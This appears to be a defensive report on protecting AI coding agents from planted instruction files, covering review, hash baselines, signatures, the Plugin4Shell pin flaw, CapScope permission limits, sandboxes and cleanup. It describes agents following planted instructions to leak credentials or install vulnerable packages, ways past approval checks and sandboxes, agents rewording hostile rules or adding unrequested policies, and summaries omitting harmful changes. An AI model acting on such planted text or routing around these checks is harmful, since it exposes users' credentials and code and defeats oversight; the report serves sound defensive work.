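GitHub lets a project name code owners, the people responsible for particular files. If the project also requires their approval, GitHub won't merge a pull request that changes those files until an owner approves it. GitLab offers a similar feature in its paid plans. A team can assign owners to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, rules folders and skills, along with the configuration files that run commands. The file that names the owners should have an owner too, or an attacker could change it first.

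Requiring a named owner to approve changes to instruction files prevents a change by a stranger or an agent from reaching the whole team because someone skimmed a large pull request and approved it. It also records who accepted the text. It doesn't guarantee a careful review, and dos Santos and colleagues rarely found substantive discussion of instruction files in pull requests. But a named owner at least can't assume that somebody else has read the file.

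Required review covers only changes that go through a merge. It would have missed the untracked AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's demonstration, and it doesn't cover files in a developer's home folder. It also doesn't protect someone who clones a stranger's project, because the stranger chooses the owners who approve changes. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it uses the instructions in the proposed branch before any owner has approved them.

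Plugins add more gaps. Red Hat (2026) points out that an MCP server's operator can change what the server returns without committing anything to the repository, so there is nothing to review. Red Hat also describes skill text as the one part of a plugin with "no automated defense".

Vaughan suggests an earlier check, a Git hook on the developer's machine that blocks commits of a changed instruction file until someone has reviewed it. This could catch an agent's edit before colleagues receive it. But the hook runs only when somebody commits, and the edited file can steer the agent until then. Developers can also skip such hooks, so the check can remind them to review the change but can't force them to.

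### Warnings about hidden characters

GitHub began warning about invisible characters before the Rules File Backdoor. Its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a notice for characters that change the direction of text and can make code look different from what a computer will run. The May 2025 warning covers hidden text more generally, including the kind Karliner had demonstrated in rules files.

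GitHub leaves the decision to the reader, advising them to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as VS Code, and check that each one is necessary. People who clone the project from the command line or paste a rule from a forum never see GitHub's warning.

Visible characters can also deceive, since some look like ordinary letters but are different characters. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote about these lookalikes two weeks after GitHub's new warning appeared. When a reader pointed to the warning, the maintainer replied that it didn't help with this problem. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), GitHub said the same day that it was working on a fix. Lookalikes matter most in web addresses, where a single one can lead to a different site.

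A project that writes its instructions in plain English can address both problems with an automatic check that rejects any character outside a short approved list. The check would not catch a malicious instruction written in ordinary letters.

### Write protection

A harness can block its agent from editing certain files or make it ask the user first. Claude Code has a list of protected paths, and Anthropic notes that each permission mode has its own rule for them. In June 2026, Anthropic added more files that can run code to the list, such as shell startup files and build tool settings (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code now asks the user before writing to these files, even in the mode that otherwise accepts file edits automatically.

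Claude Code's list of protected paths is mainly about commands. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* names ten protected folders and nine files, but neither a project's main CLAUDE.md nor its AGENTS.md. Omitting them fits Anthropic's view of instruction files as context rather than configuration, and means users don't get a prompt each time the agent records something useful. But users who turn on automatic edits shouldn't assume that Claude Code will ask before changing its own instructions.

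The mode that bypasses permissions now ignores the list. According to Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.78* (2026), a March release fixed a fault that let the agent write to protected folders in this mode without asking, but Morph reports that Anthropic has intended the mode to skip those prompts since 1 May. Rules that forbid an action still apply in every mode, so a team that wants firm protection can forbid edits to its instruction files and have the agent propose changes in its reply.

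Codex relies more on its sandbox. Vaughan reports that, by default, the agent's commands can write only inside the workspace. They therefore can't modify the global AGENTS.md in the user's home folder, but the project's own AGENTS.md is inside the workspace. Vaughan proposes a hook that checks every write to an instruction file and rejects suspicious ones. Such a hook runs reliably, but it has to recognize hostile text, and it checks only writes that the agent makes through the harness's tools.

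Approval checks can also be faulty. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a way past them in six products.

None of this controls other programs on the machine, so a malicious package that the developer installs by hand can still rewrite the file. To prevent this, NVIDIA recommends security software that protects specific files, such as Santa, a Mac tool that can restrict which programs write to them. The permitted programs would have to include Git and the developer's editor, so a malicious line in an ordinary update would still get through.

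### Settings that an administrator controls

A company can keep its most important rules outside the project. Claude Code accepts managed settings and a machine-wide CLAUDE.md from administrators, and Cursor has team rules. Codex has a requirements file that administrators enforce and that, according to Vaughan, the agent can't modify. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0-alpha.2* (2026) reports that a July test version extended Codex's support for settings delivered by device-management software, by file or from the cloud.

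In Biba's model, centrally managed instruction files have a high integrity level, and only a few people can write to them. Neither a cloned repository nor an agent with an ordinary user's rights can replace them. If the harness enforces a central rule against reading credential files, the rule still applies when a project's AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read them. A central instruction to be careful would only add text to the model's context, without that enforcement.

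The harness also has to apply the rules from the start of a session. According to ClaudeKit, some Claude Code sessions on new installations began before the managed permission rules had finished downloading, so the rules could be only partly enforced. Version 2.1.163 fixed this. It also lets administrators set minimum and maximum versions, and Claude Code won't start outside that range.

Managed settings don't verify a project's own instructions. Companies can restrict Claude Code to managed instructions, but then teams lose the project files that make the agent convenient. Codex offers a middle option. Vaughan reports that it ignores a project's instruction files if the user has marked the project as untrusted. Few people will mark their own team's repository as untrusted, though, and Mindgard found that once they trust it, the approval carries over to later sessions.

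### A hash baseline from first record to alert

A program can check whether a file has changed since review by comparing its current hash with the one recorded at review. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256.

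Workloft added a check of this kind to its daily security run in October 2026, to protect its unattended agent. It works as follows:

1. The scanner found 116 instruction and hook files in the company's 43 repositories. It stored the hash of each as the baseline.
2. On each later run, it computes the hashes again. If a file's hash matches the baseline, the scanner skips it.
3. Suppose a package has added a line to one AGENTS.md overnight. The new hash doesn't match, so the scanner opens the file. It also opens any file that isn't in the baseline.
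4. It searches the text for signs of an attack, such as unusual size, encoded passages, commands that download and run a program, or phrases typical of prompt injection.
5. If it finds any, it sends an alert to a person, who reads the file and decides whether to approve it.

Before adopting the scanner, Workloft tested it on ten planted files modeled on recent attack campaigns, and it caught all ten. Without the baseline, the scanner flagged three of the company's 116 real files, or 2.6%, which was under Workloft's 5% limit. All three were Workloft's own security hooks, which the baseline keeps from causing alerts in normal use.

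These results are encouraging for a home-made tool, but they provide little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks. Workloft wrote both the planted files and the checks with the same campaigns in mind. Even if the ten files had been a random sample of real attacks, catching all of them would put the 95% lower bound on the detection rate at only about 74%. The false-alarm figure comes from a single set of existing files, whereas in daily use the scanner checks new and changed ones.

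Workloft itself warns that a hostile instruction in plain language could get past the checks. This is because, according to Workloft, a changed hash in the fourth step alerts a person only if the text also matches a known pattern. A stricter version would send every change to a reviewer. That might be manageable for 116 files, particularly if the scanner showed only the changed lines, but it would soon become tedious if agents updated their instructions daily.

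The baseline also treats whatever it first records as good, a limit that Workloft acknowledges. A team should therefore read its files before recording them, which it needs to do only once. The team should also keep the baseline and the scanner where neither the agent nor a package can write, since anyone who can change both a file and its recorded hash can make them match.

A daily check would have been too slow to catch NVIDIA's attack, which planted the file and used it within a single task. The scanner can also check a newly downloaded or updated repository before an agent reads it, and Vaughan recommends comparing files with a baseline before each session. Neither check would catch a file that a package writes after the session has begun. For that, the harness would have to compare hashes whenever it loads a file. Claude Code supports part of this. Since March, it has fired an event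 when it loads CLAUDE.md or a rules file (Claude Code Changelog, *v2.1.69*, 2026). A team could attach a command to that event to log each file's hash and raise an alert, though by then the text may already be on its way to the model.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature gives some evidence of who wrote a file, which a hash can't. The author signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A provenance record is a signed statement of where something came from, such as the repository and automated build that produced a package.

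GitHub can require signed commits on a branch, and npm displays provenance records for packages whose publishers supply them. These features can cover instruction files distributed in a repository or package, although they were not designed for that purpose. AGENTS.md is plain text with no standard place for a signature, so a harness that opens one has no signature to check unless someone has supplied one separately.

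Signatures would help most when an attacker takes over the source of a file. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier finding that 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents were hijacked through their repositories. If users' software had required the original author's signature on each skill, a new owner of the repository couldn't have passed the check without also stealing the signing key. The figures are AIR's own, and the company sells a vetted marketplace for such add-ons.

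A signature doesn't show that the signer meant well. The people who published malicious skills on ClawHub could have signed them all. A signature can also be misleading about who wrote a change. Many developers set up Git to sign their commits automatically, so an agent that commits from a developer's account may sign with the developer's key. The commit then carries a trusted person's signature even if that person never read the change. Giving agents separate keys would fix this and would let a team require a human signature on changes to instruction files.

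### Pinned versions and Plugin4Shell

Pinning means asking for one exact version of a package or plugin instead of the latest. It protects users if the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, replaces a harmless version with a malicious one. NVIDIA recommends it for dependencies, since a pinned package can't start rewriting AGENTS.md after an update. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious, or if a skill fetches its instructions from elsewhere each time it runs. It also delays security fixes.

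Plugin marketplaces for coding agents pin each plugin to a Git commit. A reviewer examines the plugin at that commit, the marketplace's catalog records the commit's identifier, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit. Git computes the identifier from the contents, so the catalog works like a hash baseline. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give the agent different code. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent then reported a clean install at the pinned commit.

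The victim didn't have to click anything or make a mistake. Teams that had reviewed and pinned their plugins were also exposed. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later changes of this kind in the repository.

AIR found the flaw in May and reported it to all four companies in June:

| Product | Fix | What the company has published |
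|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it | Google confirmed this to AIR on 4 August |

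Constantin says the fix is one line of code that compares what the agent has installed with the pin and stops if they differ. Marketplaces can't add this check because the installation happens inside the agent. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by restricting where plugins are hosted, but not the form that affected Gemini CLI.

AIR overstates its case when it calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, because the Rules File Backdoor came out 18 months earlier. Still, four companies made the same mistake in a feature whose only purpose was to prevent substitution. Ordinary use would never have revealed it, because legitimate plugins installed correctly whether or not the agent checked them. Finding such a fault requires giving the check something it should reject, as Workloft did with its ten planted files.

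Keeping the agent up to date is now enough for Claude Code and Codex, which are both many releases past the fixed versions. But Anthropic's silence made that harder for cautious companies that read release notes before they update. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, which many companies' scanners use to find outdated software. Claude Code's minimum-version setting lets a company block older copies from starting.

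### Which protection covers which route

Hostile text can arrive with a repository or a published skill, other software can write it, or the agent can write it. The protections cover these routes unevenly:

| Protection | Arrival with a repository or skill | Change by other software | Change by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review | Covers changes to the team's own projects, not a stranger's project | Only if someone commits the change | Only if someone commits the change |
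| Hidden-character warning | Helps people who read the file on GitHub | Only once the file is on GitHub | Only once the file is on GitHub |
| Harness's write protection | None | None for programs outside the harness's control | Strong for listed files, which may not include AGENTS.md |
| File protection by security software | None | Strong, except through permitted programs | Depends on which programs are permitted |
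| Centrally managed settings | Can limit what the agent does or which files load | Protect the central files only | Protect the central files only |
| Hash baseline | Catches later changes, not text present at the start | Catches the change at the next check | Catches the change at the next check |
| Signatures and provenance | Show who published the file, if someone verifies them | Reveal the change, if someone verifies before loading | Reveal the change, unless the agent can sign as the user |
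| Pinned versions | Prevent later substitution, if the agent verifies the pin | Keep a safe dependency from turning hostile | None |

A small team could get most of the benefit from required review, exact version pins and a hash check before each session, none of which needs a special product. Someone who works mainly with strangers' projects benefits much less, because most of these protections compare a file with an earlier version that somebody trusted, and a newly cloned project has no trusted earlier version.

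The agent's own edits are the hardest to handle, because the team wants some of them. Gadgil and colleagues recommend separating memory into levels, so that less trusted files can supply facts but can't override safety rules. A project would then have one file for notes the agent may update freely, such as the current test command, and another that only people can change. This separation follows Biba's rule against writing up and keeps much of the convenience of letting the agent make edits.

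The harness can enforce who writes to each file, but it has to rely on the model to treat the notes file as information rather than instructions. Even information can affect what an agent does. If a note says the project uses a certain version of a package, an agent will reasonably install that version. In *Bad Memory*, the instruction to install a vulnerable package was in this kind of file, and Opus 4.7 usually followed it.

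## Limiting the damage and removing a planted instruction

After a harness loads a hostile instruction file, the harm depends mainly on what the agent can access and how long the text remains.

### Permissions that a file can't widen

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, an addition to the open-source coding agent Pi. CapScope limits what an agent can do after following hostile text, but isn't designed to recognize that text.

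Its basic unit is a capability c = (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test of a tool call's details, such as whether a path lies inside a certain folder. A capability covers a call if the call has effect e and passes φ. The harness keeps the capabilities outside the model's context, so nothing the model reads or writes can change them.

A session runs as follows:

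1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. The harness checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it.
3. The main agent hands parts of the job to subagents and proposes capabilities for each. The harness grants a capability c′ = (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that everything that passes φ′ also passes φ.
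4. The harness checks every tool call against the capabilities of the agent that made it.

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix, and AGENTS.md contains an instruction to run a maintenance program that the fix doesn't need. The model may well follow the instruction and request the command. If no capability covers the command, the harness blocks it and returns the reason to the model. The harness can also prompt the user to approve one extra capability, but the model can't approve its own request.

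CapScope can set permissions separately for each subagent, so that only the one making a repair can change source code. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow those changes for the repair, so the subagent that runs the tests could make them too.

### What CapScope prevented and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects with one bug each. They placed a hostile instruction in one of five places, including AGENTS.md, and ran every combination three times under each of four sets of limits. The instruction was to run a program or write to a file in the project, either of which might have been legitimate in another task.

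| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of prohibited actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list covered familiar dangers, such as deleting files or reading private keys. It made almost no difference because the hostile actions looked ordinary. With CapScope, the model still attempted the hostile action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness rather than the model.

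All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, where 3 of 15 attempts worked. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed because the harness may have granted more than a subtask needed, or because the hostile text may have influenced how the main agent described a subtask, so that a subagent received the permission the attacker needed through the normal procedure. AGENTS.md was also the most effective place to plant an attack under the shared policy, with 11 successes in 15 attempts. With so few runs, CapScope's true failure rate for AGENTS.md could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, so the overall figure of 3 in 75 understates the risk from instruction files.

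CapScope only slightly reduced the number of completed repairs. In two of its seven failures, the first prediction had left out permission to change the source code. In two more, a subagent without that permission found the correct repair, but the repair never reached the subagent that could make it. The other three runs had working code but reached the time limit.

The delay was larger. CapScope more than doubled the mean time, although five runs that hit the 15-minute limit inflated that mean. The median was 208 seconds. Some of the extra time came from the agent retrying the hostile action after a refusal. Every run contained an attack, so the results don't show how much CapScope would slow down ordinary work.

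Larger projects would probably be harder for CapScope. It makes its prediction before reading AGENTS.md, so hostile text in the file can't affect the ceiling, but the prediction also can't account for an unusual test command the file specifies. Users could approve such commands as they came up, but they would have to answer more prompts. Bouras and colleagues used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and didn't test large changes to existing code.

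CapScope also doesn't check the content of a permitted change. If a hostile rule leads the agent to write weak encryption in the file it is supposed to repair, the capability still allows the edit.

### Sandboxes, networks, workspaces and credentials

CapScope has to allow the test command, and tests run the project's own code, which can do things the harness doesn't detect. A sandbox addresses this by having the operating system restrict a program and everything it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) recommends operating-system-level control because attackers often reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one.

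NVIDIA's red team considers three restrictions mandatory. The sandbox should block network connections except to known destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block the agent from changing any configuration file, including CLAUDE.md and rules files. The last restriction applies even if the user approves the change, so a person would have to make every edit by hand. This would prevent an agent from copying hostile text into its own instructions, but it would also end the common practice of letting agents keep these files up to date.

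NVIDIA warns that many products sandbox only shell commands, while hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. Such a sandbox would do little against the commands that the Miasma worm set to run at the start of an agent session. NVIDIA therefore recommends running the editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. For stronger separation, it recommends a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, because a flaw in a shared operating system could let code escape.

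Anthropic's view of sandboxing has become more cautious. In October 2025, its *Beyond permission prompts* said that with a sandbox "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In May 2026, its *How we contain Claude across products* described a case in which data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed. Hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox's network limit didn't block the upload because it had to permit connections to Anthropic, which Cowork needs to run.

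Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account each request uses. It concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything an agent can do there. This is a serious problem for coding agents because they often need GitHub and npm, which accept uploads from anyone with an account. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers also got data out of an NVIDIA agent sandbox through approved channels.

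Short-lived workspaces limit how long planted text and stolen access last. NVIDIA suggests creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly. This removes an untracked AGENTS.md and any passwords left from earlier work, but a committed hostile file returns when the repository is next downloaded. Rebuilding also doesn't undo code that has already left the workspace, as the harmful change did in NVIDIA's attack on Codex.

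Narrow credentials limit the damage a successful attack can do. NVIDIA recommends starting the agent with no credentials and supplying only what the current task requires, preferably through a service that issues short-lived ones. Claude Cowork gets a separate token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. But an attacker can still misuse the access that a legitimate task requires, for example by getting an agent with permission to publish code to publish malicious code.

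| Protection | What it can prevent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Actions the task doesn't need | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Sandbox | Access to the rest of the machine | Damage inside the workspace; commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Network limits | Data sent to unknown destinations | Data sent through permitted services |
| Short-lived workspace | Leftover files and passwords | Committed text; code that has already left |
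| Narrow credentials | Access to unrelated systems | Misuse of the access the task requires |

None of these protections can stop an agent from writing insecure code that looks like ordinary work. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. The Rules File Backdoor, for example, would have harmed a website's visitors, whom a sandbox on the developer's machine doesn't protect. Teams have to catch such code through review and testing, as they would with code from a careless or dishonest programmer.

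Isolation can also hinder defenders. Companies told Anthropic that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve its logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Relying on the model to refuse

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust against prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

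These results may not carry over to instruction files, because a model can resist text on a web page partly by recognizing that it didn't come from the user. That clue was missing in an internal security test Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its defenses rely on what the user intends, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the request came from the user. The harness presents a planted CLAUDE.md as the user's text too, so a model that does well in the browser tests could still follow it, although Opus 4.7 refused the planted credential instruction in *Bad Memory*.

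A second model that reviews actions helps, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 83% figure is for overeager agents, not for attackers, who can try again with different wording. Gadgil and colleagues note that published defenses against prompt injection have generally failed against attackers who adapt to them.

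Human approval is an unreliable safeguard. Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, which may help users pay more attention to each one. Anthropic now recommends limiting the agent's environment first and using the model's judgment as an additional layer of defense. This seems right because a better model causes harm less often, but the environment determines how much damage a single failure can do.

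### What governments ask for

Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend a similar but more restrictive approach in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Few software companies could follow this literally, since they already use coding agents on the products they sell. The detailed recommendations are more practical:

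- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.
- The system should check authorization at every request, because an attacker can exploit an old approval.
- Credentials should expire when the job is done.
- People, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval.
- Agents should have no write access to logs.

Several current products fall short of this list because an old approval still applies after a project's configuration changes, and many agents can edit their own settings. CapScope comes much closer because it checks each call and keeps permissions where the agent cannot change them.

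The advisory doesn't mention AGENTS.md or rules files. Its closest recommendation is to apply cryptographic integrity checks to "task definitions and constraints", which could reasonably include instruction files. It also calls for tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and for a way to return to a known-good version. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on agents used in cyber defense, including live monitoring and a way to halt them. Neither document explains how to clean up after a planted instruction, so defenders have to work that out from the known cases.

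### Finding every copy

The team should first stop any agents that may have loaded the planted instruction, including scheduled ones. It should then search for the instruction with ordinary tools rather than an agent, because a new agent session in the same folder could load the hostile file again.

Deleting the line someone noticed may not be enough. In one of the *Bad Memory* tests, GPT-5.2 moved a hostile instruction from a note into AGENTS.md and reworded it, so a search for the original sentence would have missed it. It is better to search for what the text refers to, such as a package or a web address. Opus 4.7 flagged a hostile rule but left it in place for the user to delete, so a warning in an agent's reply doesn't mean the agent has removed the rule.

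An attacker may also plant more than one instruction. Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in 70% of first sessions, but in none of ten later sessions that followed a session with the blatant credential instruction. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the blatant instruction made the model more suspicious. If so, removing only the obvious instruction could leave a subtler one that the agent then follows more readily.

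Restoring the last reviewed version is therefore safer than editing the current one, and a hash baseline can show which files have changed since. Restoring the file also removes anything an agent added on its own. When GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 deleted the credit card rule, they replaced it with a new policy that the user had never requested.

The search has to go beyond the project's main folder. Anthropic warns that planted text can return from product memory, CLAUDE.md files, attached workspaces and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. The search also has to cover other branches, untracked files, personal instruction files and shared skills folders.

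Investigators can spread a planted instruction by accident. After the phishing test, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in an internal Slack discussion before someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. It would be safer for defenders to keep samples where no agent can read them.

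### Settings, credentials and code

Deleting a planted instruction doesn't undo what an agent or a malicious package did while the instruction was there. The team should also check hooks, registered MCP servers, saved approvals, editor tasks and shell startup files, in the project and in the user's home folder. In the Downloads case, a successful attack would have left a server that kept starting after somebody deleted the file.

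The team should revoke exposed credentials at once but issue new ones only on a clean machine, since a surviving hook could steal those too. It is often hard to tell which credentials leaked. Anthropic notes that after an agent has sent data through an authorized service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. It is therefore safer to replace every credential the agent could read. There will be far fewer to replace if the agent received only the credentials each task required.

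The team should next review the code that agents wrote while the planted text was present. Git can show when somebody committed a hostile file, but if the file was untracked, the team may have to start from the last date when it knows the file was clean. Reviewers should read the actual changes, including new dependencies, because an agent's summary may omit the harmful part, as it did in NVIDIA's demonstration.

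Old code can also influence later sessions, as it did with Haiku 4.5 in *Bad Memory*. If a team deletes the rule but keeps the code, the agent still has an example to copy.

Maintainers of a shared project have to warn the people who forked or cloned it, because their copies still contain the planted instruction. They should name the affected files and versions and tell people to check their settings and credentials. The warning should describe the instruction without quoting it, because some people will ask an agent to read the warning.
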